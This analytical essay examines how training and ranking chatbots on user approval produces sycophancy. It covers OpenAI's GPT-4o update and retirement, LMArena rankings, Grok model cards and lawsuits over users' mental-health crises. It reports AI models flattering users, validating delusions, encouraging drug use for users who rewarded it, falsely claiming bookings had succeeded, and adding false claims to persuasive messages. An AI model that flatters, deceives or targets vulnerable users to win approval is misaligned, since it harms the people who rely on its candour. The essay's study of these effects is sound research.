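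The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, describes how OpenAI used people's choices to train GPT-4o. The article also appears on a blog as Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025). Unnamed people who worked on the model said ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

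Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena, the public voting site, it did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. One person said the method had produced a "wow" rise in daily users.

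If these sources are right, the April update added the thumbs signal to a system that already learned from users' preferences. That may be why Altman considered the March version too sycophantic as well. The gap between the internal tests and the votes doesn't prove that voters were rewarding flattery, because they may have liked clearer writing or a friendlier tone, which science tests would miss.

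OpenAI also tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily users on internal dashboards and shared the figures with employees in company meetings, according to Schechner and colleagues. When the company retired the model, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported that OpenAI had credited it with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The evidence of formal targets is weaker for April. Neither the October goal for daily users nor the missed target of a billion weekly users shows that managers launched HH to reach a set number of users.

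Plaintiffs make a stronger accusation. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man who nearly died blames GPT-4o and alleges that OpenAI designed it "to maximize engagement". His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission, from its first post about the April update, that the model's answers had become too supportive. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It admitted a mistake, but not a plan to hook people.

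Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's age-specific protections and promised further improvements, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Internal records of the A/B test and the launch discussion would be much better evidence than the complaints, and the lawsuits may eventually make them public.

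### Who complained

People who think the market limits flattery can point out that OpenAI reversed the update within days of a public outcry. But the people who complained may have differed from those in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, while the test averaged the reactions of everyone in it, including the many people who never post about ChatGPT.

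A small minority could have produced the outcry. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 10,000 disliked the flattery enough to post about it, 50,000 people would have complained. In a test with 100,000 participants, the same rate would give ten people, too few to noticeably change the average. The test results and the outcry could therefore both reflect real reactions, with most users mildly pleased and a few very annoyed.

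Tastes may also have changed after the release. Some people probably enjoyed the praise at first and then tired of it, which a short trial would miss. OpenAI conceded that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Publicity may have mattered too. Someone in the trial who was told that their business idea was brilliant could believe it, but after the release they could see online that ChatGPT also praised bad ideas, such as a soggy cereal cafe.

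Usage figures from that weekend would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI monitored them, but neither of its posts reports whether people came back more or less often. If return visits fell, the company was responding to ordinary market pressure, because it was losing customers. If they stayed high, embarrassment and concern about harm led OpenAI to withdraw a version that was still succeeding by the company's own measure. The second possibility is less reassuring, because embarrassment leads a company to act only when the flattery is obvious enough to mock.

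The update was also unusually easy to reverse. The previous version was ready to use and had performed well enough to be the default for weeks. A company that had spent a year building a more engaging model and had no replacement ready would have had a much stronger reason to wait for the complaints to fade.

### Whether users would have noticed less flattery

The March version is the best available evidence on milder flattery. OpenAI described it as more balanced when restoring it, but Altman's remarks put it among the sycophantic versions. No user backlash had forced OpenAI to withdraw it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails in March from people who said the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had. The emails were one of the first warnings that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed, but in the company's statistics, people like these would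 have looked like very satisfied customers.

Users' complaints led OpenAI to remove HH's extra flattery within a few days, but the flattery that remained lasted more than three months, until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. They describe the chatbot acting as a yes-man for some people throughout the spring and summer, well after HH was withdrawn. The extent to which ChatGPT caused such crises is disputed, and Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI is among those who consider the question open.

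People might also have missed HH's flattery if OpenAI had reached the same level in ten small steps. Each version might have looked slightly better than the last, and no A/B test would have compared the tenth with the first. Measuring each version's sycophancy against a fixed standard would reveal the drift.

OpenAI promised to add such tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results were good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it planned an extra trial with volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first post, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. These sensible changes reduce the influence of short-term reactions on which version ships, but OpenAI did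 not promise to stop training on users' reactions.

In the spring, OpenAI had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy. By October, it was using the same term for a push to grow faster. In December, with Google gaining ground, Altman declared a "code red". In a memo, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, takes the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that increased sycophancy, which goes further than Altman's quoted words. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety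 testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

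## What training and ranking models on approval does to them

OpenAI's April 2025 update might have been sycophantic only because the company chose a bad mix of reward signals. If the effect is general, other models trained on approval should also become more sycophantic, and people should tend to prefer sycophantic answers. Researchers had begun testing these predictions by 2022, and later work has narrowed some of the early conclusions.

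### Early studies, 2023 and 2024

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether the people whose choices train chatbots prefer answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from which crowdworkers had picked the better one, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being picked. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects, but no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it.

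"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually favoured corrections that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so the problem may be worse when users rate answers to their own questions.

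Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked, and to repeat users' mistakes, as Anthropic trained it against this reward model. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

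In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use when users wanted it to, and telling customers it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

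In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. Training leads to this behaviour because it earns the highest average score. If users give one point for an answer they like and nothing otherwise, a chatbot that is candid with everyone averages 0.98 points, one that encourages everyone averages 0.02, and one that encourages only the 2% and is candid with the rest averages 1. A company that looked at average ratings would see a small improvement.

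Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect the change. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking experiment it led the chatbot to talk people out of their trips instead of lying to them.

These results show what training can do when some users reliably reward harm, but not how often real users do so. In Meta's trial with real heart reactions, the side effects were much milder, such as a tendency to end conversations early. There is better evidence that models adjust their agreement to the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different invented person also raised it, so part of the effect does not come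 from tailoring answers to the individual.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, which complicates the evidence from 2023. In a Meta study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had an AI grader judge both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

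They applied it to three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Crowdworkers acting as the user | Visitors to LMArena | Paid annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
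| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. This weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But it doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Sharma and colleagues counted truthfulness as a separate feature and still found that agreement made a response more likely to be preferred.

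LMArena is the worrying exception because its visitors favoured agreement most when a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, where flattery can do the most damage to relationships. They judged answers to their own questions, while the annotators in five countries took part in a project designed to study diverse values. The groups also saw different conversations, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from having a personal stake in the answer.

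The results from the five-country project suggest that researchers can remove most of the bias by changing who rates the answers and what they ask the raters to consider. A company therefore probably has more control over sycophancy than *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) implies. That paper argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater picked the better one or merely the more agreeable one.

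Even a weak preference can have a large effect, however, because training can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* summarises the argument as saying that the problem arises when, among the answers a model gives before RLHF, agreeable ones already tend to earn higher rewards.

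A standard formula gives a sense of the possible size. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, and β is the strength of that penalty. If every flattering answer scores δ points more than every candid one, training that runs to completion gives

odds of flattery after training = odds before training × e^(δ/β)

Suppose 10% of the model's answers are flattering at the start and δ is 0.2, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means raters pick the flattering answer 55% of the time. With a strong penalty (β = 0.5), the share of flattering answers rises to 14%. With a weak one (β = 0.1), it rises to 45%. The same ratings could therefore produce a slightly flattering model or a very flattering one, depending on how hard the company trains on them. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict any product's behaviour, because real answers differ in many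 other ways and developers often stop training early.

Training on an AI judge's scores can create the same pressure even when no users vote. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. Rewarding these values can evidently make a model more sycophantic, but the effect was modest even though the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause problems. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

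### Models that compete for an audience

Approval can also come from people other than the user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over customers, voters and social media readers. The title refers to an essay about competitions in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep up.

The study used two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. Each model wrote competing versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winners. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the results for that variant on products, candidates and stories not used in training. Another model, GPT-4o,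 checked the messages for false content.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

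False content became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. Its "6.3% increase in sales" refers to a 56.3% win rate in simulated comparisons, with no real purchases. The summary pairs that gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method with the 56.3% win rate raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

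It is also unclear how much of the false content won approval. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but barely more popular, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Some of the increase in false content may be a side effect of training a model further on its own writing. Researchers could check this by training another copy on randomly chosen messages.

Real people shared some of the simulated audience's taste, choosing the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons between product descriptions (56%). But they saw only the descriptions, so they couldn't check the claims. A real seller who falsely advertises a silicone case also has to deal with returns, bad reviews and consumer protection law, none of which the simulation included. The results therefore apply best to messages that the audience can't easily check and never has reason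 to revisit, such as a false detail in a news post.

### Rankings by user vote

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, turns visitors' votes into ratings with another form of the Bradley–Terry formula. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(a voter prefers A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

In November 2025, xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), reported that the new model had a rating of 1483, a "commanding margin of 31 points" over the best model from any other company. Under the rating formula, a 31-point lead means that voters would prefer Grok 4.1 to that model about 54% of the time. Small differences in taste can therefore decide which model ranks first, and a company can gain a few points by making its model more pleasant without making it more capable.

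*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena also let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models LMArena also ranks. They disclosed this and said Cohere's experience with the ranking had prompted the study.

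To test how much luck could affect scores under this policy, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true rating. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, although internal tests had rated both highly. By choosing among different versions, a company can select for voters' tastes as well as for luck.

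The best-known case is the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in April 2025. It took second place, but it was an experimental model that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the model Meta released to the public later ranked far lower. People who chose Llama 4 because of the ranking got a different model from the one voters had liked. The episode suggests that a company can tune a model's manner to please voters, but it doesn't show how much of the appeal was flattery, since voters may have just enjoyed a livelier style.

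Training on LMArena data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from the site's prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The gain could reflect useful skills as well as pleasing habits.

LMArena now estimates how much extra length, headings, bold type and lists help an answer win, and removes that advantage from its ratings. This makes it harder to win by padding an answer, but it doesn't correct for unwarranted agreement, because a model can still tell voters in a short, plain answer that they were right to cut off their sister. LMArena could correct for agreement in the same way, using a grader like that of Bhattacharjee and colleagues to flag answers that agree with invalid claims. That would be much harder than counting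 headings, since the grader would have to judge who was right.

### Releases with figures for both popularity and sycophancy

Grok 4.1 is the clearest published case of a model becoming both more popular and more sycophantic. In a two-week blind trial that xAI ran in live use, users preferred Grok 4.1's answers to the previous model's 64.78% of the time. Grok 4 had ranked 33rd on LMArena, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 ranked first and second. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports a much higher sycophancy rate for Grok 4.1 than for Grok 4.

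| Model | LMArena | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 33rd | 7% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning before it answers (November 2025) | 1st | 19% |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly (November 2025) | 2nd | 23% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | Not reported by xAI | 4% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents (April 2026) | Not reported by xAI | 3% |

The test asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. In one example, the user asks for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate and guesses nitrogen. A sycophantic model agrees. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and reported that this worked. That claim is consistent with the higher rate if the model was even more sycophantic before that training.

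The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the model's greater empathy may have made it less candid. This is plausible because xAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style and personality, with other AI models as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a similar setup and found that rewarding empathy raised inappropriate agreement. They also cite another experiment in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

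But the figures don't show that people preferred Grok 4.1 because it was sycophantic. Few users ask a chatbot about sodium bicarbonate while suggesting nitrogen, so this behaviour can hardly explain a lead of nearly 30 percentage points in everyday use. xAI also reported that Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors when people asked for information. The sycophancy may have been a side effect of training for personality, and most users may never have noticed it.

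xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that training can also reduce sycophancy. During training, xAI lowered the reward when an AI judge detected bad behaviour. The resulting model had a lower sycophancy rate than Grok 4. In a separate audit, it validated users' delusions 2% of the time, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1 and 4% for Grok 4. However, when xAI gave it the same question from users with opposite beliefs, its answers differed substantially in 35% to 38% of cases, about the same as for Grok 4. The penalties apparently reduced its acceptance of wrong answers more than its tendency to adjust to people's opinions. The report contains no preference figure, so we can't tell whether the more candid model was less popular.

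Later figures are even harder to use. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives sycophancy rates of 0.04% for Grok 4.6 and 0.01% for Grok 4.5. These rates come from a different internal test, so they don't show that sycophancy has fallen a hundredfold since Grok 4.20. Both are also so close to zero that they are weak evidence of which model is more candid.

Gemini 3 is a better counterexample, although its approval rating and sycophancy results come from different organisations. Google announced it the day after Grok 4.1, with an LMArena rating of 1501. xAI's announcement implies that no earlier Google model had scored above 1452, so Google's top rating rose by at least 49 points. In Keough's tests, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was clearly less sycophantic than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it was also the main judge. Apparently a model can become both more popular and less sycophantic if it also improves in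 other ways. There could still be a trade-off, because an equally capable but more flattering Gemini 3 might have scored higher.

### When approval and candour diverge

Approval and candour seem to diverge most when raters can't check an answer or have a personal stake in it, and when the company trains hard on their choices without a strong signal favouring candour. That signal can be simple. Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversations it was scoring. Training on approval therefore does tend to make the two diverge, but companies can often reduce this effect if they measure sycophancy and are willing to lose whatever approval it brings.

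We don't know how much approval that is. We could find out only if companies published a preference figure and a sycophancy figure for every release, using the same tests each time. xAI changed its test, so even its own figures can't all be compared with each other. Companies should also report preference for personal advice separately, so that gains in coding don't hide a loss there.

Figures for released models alone could mislead, because companies choose which models to release. Suppose popularity and candour are unrelated among the candidates, and a company releases any candidate that does very well on either. The released models will include many that are popular but sycophantic and many that are candid but unpopular, so popularity and candour will seem to conflict even though they don't. Companies should therefore publish the figures for rejected candidates too. OpenAI made many versions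 before its April 2025 update and Meta tested 27 before Llama 4, so a single release could provide dozens of comparisons. If the more candid candidates were consistently less popular among people seeking personal advice, even when equally capable, that would be strong evidence that approval and candour conflict.

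## The retirement of GPT-4o and the users who opposed it

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back within days after users protested. It removed the model again in February 2026 and kept it retired, even though users protested more than before. People can cite the first outcome as evidence that user demand works against safety, and the second as evidence that companies can resist that demand.

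### From August 2025 to February 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration, so the company probably didn't expect many people to mourn it. Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that each account lost GPT-4o as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period.

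OpenAI first retired GPT-4o to simplify the choice of models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later called the removal "a miss" and said users' "level of attachment" had surprised him. On this account, safety didn't motivate the first retirement, though OpenAI already knew of a safety problem. Shortly before launching GPT-5, it had written that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

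Sources disagree about how quickly GPT-4o returned, probably because OpenAI restored it in stages. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* says OpenAI partly restored it within 24 hours, while Platformer dates Altman's announcement to Sunday. On Friday, Altman promised to bring it back for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. Over the weekend they could find it behind a setting for older models, as Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reports. By Tuesday 12 August it was in the main menu for all paying users, but free users did not get it back.

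OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, two smaller models and the original GPT-5. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

GPT-4o also remained in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. Wu reports that the newest remaining version dates from November 2024. Someone who had grown attached to GPT-4o during 2025 could therefore reach only an older version.

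OpenAI has since given more notice for some models than the 15 days it gave GPT-4o's users. In May 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 with 30 days' notice and o3 with 90, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI said in its announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Press estimates of how many people this represented varied widely. AIChief's *Why the GPT-4o backlash proves AI companions are more dangerous* estimated 800,000, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Both numbers are inferences, because OpenAI gave only the percentage and didn't specify whether it was a share of daily or weekly users.

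A daily figure also misses people who chose the model less often. If every user chose it two days a week, the weekly number of users would be 3.5 times the daily number.

More importantly, the 0.1% figure is a share of all users, most of whom could not have chosen GPT-4o. It was available only to users paying at least $20 a month, who had to pick it from a sub-menu for every new chat, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. If one user in twelve pays, as in December 2026, then 0.1% of all users is about 1.2% of paying users. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, since we don't know how many of the users OpenAI counted were paying in January.

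People also rarely change the model they are given. Before GPT-5, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. Within days of the launch, when ChatGPT could switch to one automatically, 24% did. Willison (2025), who quotes these numbers from Altman, takes them as a sign that few people had used the model menu. Some subscribers who preferred GPT-4o probably accepted the default, and those who selected it again for every chat must have cared a lot.

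OpenAI's own decisions may also have reduced the figure. After ChatGPT began switching sensitive conversations to a more cautious model in September 2025, people who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations had less reason to select it. Altman had announced in August that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep older models (Willison, 2025), but the company also controlled the price, the model menu and the switching, all of which affected usage. The 0.1% figure shows that few people used GPT-4o under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how many would have used it if it had been as easy to select as the newest model.

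### What the protesters wrote

About 27% of the 1,482 posts in Lai's study of the first protest expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it as a tool. Almost 59% fitted none of the study's ten categories. Both motives were more common among people who explained themselves. Of the 611 posts that fitted at least one category, 66% expressed attachment and 31% described reliance, with some doing both.

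Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, and follows the campaign until the end of March 2026. The campaign's own analysis used the same number of posts from the same hashtag, so the two analyses are almost certainly not independent evidence. Posting peaked in August, when OpenAI first removed the model, and again, at a higher level, around the final retirement in February.

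About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reasons were trust or an ongoing relationship with the model (37% of these posts), its style and the quality of its answers (31%), and users' rights (29%). In 28%, users said no other model was an adequate replacement. A post could have up to two reasons.

These results are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the campaign wanted to save, labelled the posts. So far Wu has checked only the labels for reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, using five AI models and one human researcher. The models and the researcher mostly agreed on the main categories, but agreed less often on the combination of reasons in each post.

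Neither study can tell us what most GPT-4o users thought, since people who accepted the change had no reason to post under the hashtag.

### Why attachment makes a model costly to withdraw

When a company replaces a spreadsheet program, it can make up for a missing feature by improving others. This doesn't work well for someone who is attached to a particular model. One user in Lai's study, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." That user would see a successor as somebody else even if it were better at mathematics or just as warm.

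Attachment also takes time to develop. Wu cites a 12-week study by Skjuve and colleagues, in which most of the 25 users of the companion app Replika formed a relationship with their chatbot gradually. If a company keeps a model for a long time because people like it, and evidence of harm emerges late, more users will be attached to the model by the time the company wants to withdraw it.

Replika's maker had already faced this problem in February 2023, when it removed erotic role-play from the app. Ciriello and colleagues, whose case study Lai cites, found that users experienced the change as equivalent to their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. The next month, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version, while newcomers had to use the new one.

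Replika's compromise spared people who were already attached and prevented new attachments to the old version. Under OpenAI's compromise in August 2025, access to GPT-4o depended on payment instead. Someone who first subscribed in September could become attached to the model, while a free user who had confided in it for a year lost access. Replika also had a stronger commercial reason than OpenAI to give way, because companionship was its main product and the grieving users were its core customers.

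A small group of attached users can have more influence than its size suggests, partly because the people a model would go on to harm don't know it yet. Users attached to GPT-4o knew what they would lose, while someone it would have drawn into a delusion the next month had no reason to campaign for its removal. The protesters were also persistent. The accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average, and their posts received 58 million views. A press report quoted by the link blog skybrian-links called these users "a powerful consumer bloc" and put the membership of one of their best-known forums at 48,000.

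OpenAI wrote in its retirement announcement that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the company added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The tastes of a small group thus affected models that hundreds of millions of people used. But three days before the retirement, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.2 to make its answers "more measured and grounded in tone".

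### Whether OpenAI retired the model for safety

The announcement gave two reasons for the retirement, low usage and better successors, and didn't mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found it difficult to contain its potential for harm and preferred to push users towards safer models.

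According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" had made a similar argument in public in November 2025, writing, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The post, since deleted, shows that at least one employee objected to the model itself, though roon may have had no part in the decision to retire it.

Other facts suggest that the retirement was routine. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that each extra model needs support, testing and safety monitoring. OpenAI also left a version of GPT-4o in the API, so it probably didn't think the model was too dangerous for any use. It may have thought the model was dangerous mainly in long personal conversations in ChatGPT.

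Lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to act. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy* reports that a California judge had consolidated 13 suits alleging harm from ChatGPT by the week of the retirement. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 there were at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, and Florida had become the first US state to sue.

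The plaintiffs often blame the model's validating style. In a suit filed that month, the mother of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025, alleges that ChatGPT validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts, criticised her partner and urged her to keep talking to it. Earlier complaints allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google presented a rival model. The parents of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an accidental overdose, allege that GPT-4o gave him dangerous advice about combining drugs (Engadget, *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*).

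OpenAI replied to the Nelson suit that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". A spokesperson added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that the company had kept improving its responses in sensitive situations with advice from mental health experts. OpenAI now cites the model's absence when it answers claims of harm, although its retirement announcement attributed the decision to usage and improved successors. The company may have left safety out of the announcement because plaintiffs could have quoted it as an admission.

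Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT had reinforced troubling ideas about life and death since January, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in mid-February, so if the allegations are true, doing so did not remove the danger.

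Safety was therefore probably part of the reason for the second retirement, but demand seems to have affected its timing. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, soon after acknowledging the model's failures with vulnerable users. It then waited six months to retire the model again, until few people were choosing it and OpenAI considered the replacements warm enough. That delay is the clearest sign in this case that users' wishes worked against a safer choice. Restricting the model to paying users and switching sensitive messages to other models presumably limited the harm in the meantime.

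### Why the second protest failed

In August, OpenAI had little idea how many users it might lose. Most of its 700 million weekly users had been using GPT-4o by default, and they had no warning. Some of their anger was about other problems. The part of ChatGPT that chose a model for each message broke on launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI could calm people quickly by bringing GPT-4o back because it was still running the model in the API.

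By February, the company had six months of usage data and could estimate the most it stood to lose:

| Basis of the estimate | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Monthly revenue at $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million daily users | 100,000 | $2 million |
| 800 million weekly users | 800,000 | $16 million |

OpenAI was taking in about $10 billion a quarter by late 2026, or $3.3 billion a month. If all 800,000 users had cancelled at $20 a month, it would have lost about 0.5% of its monthly revenue. The true share could have been higher, because revenue was probably lower in February and some people paid more than $20 or used GPT-4o only occasionally. A fast-growing company could still have absorbed the loss easily.

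The protesters' threat to leave was also weak, which made their anger easier for OpenAI to ignore. Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that people protested rather than switched because they thought their companion could exist only on OpenAI's service. While GPT-4o was still available, cancelling meant losing the companion sooner.

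Users' attachment to a model can therefore delay its withdrawal and influence what replaces it, but these users could not prevent GPT-4o's retirement. A company that depends on companionship, such as Replika, might have found the same protest much harder to resist.

### What cancellations would reveal

The best measure of the pressure would be how many people stopped paying. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the August reversal to cancellations, but OpenAI has not published the number for either month.

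A total for February 2026 wouldn't be enough, because some subscribers leave every month anyway. OpenAI would need to compare subscribers who regularly chose GPT-4o with others who had subscribed for as long and used ChatGPT as much. Suppose that 4% of each group normally cancel in a month, and that after the retirement the figures rise to 14% for GPT-4o's users and 5% for the others. The effect of the retirement is then

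(14 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 9 percentage points

If GPT-4o had 800,000 regular users and 9% of them cancelled, the company would lose 72,000 subscribers. It should track them for several months, since some may have cancelled in anger and may later resubscribe.

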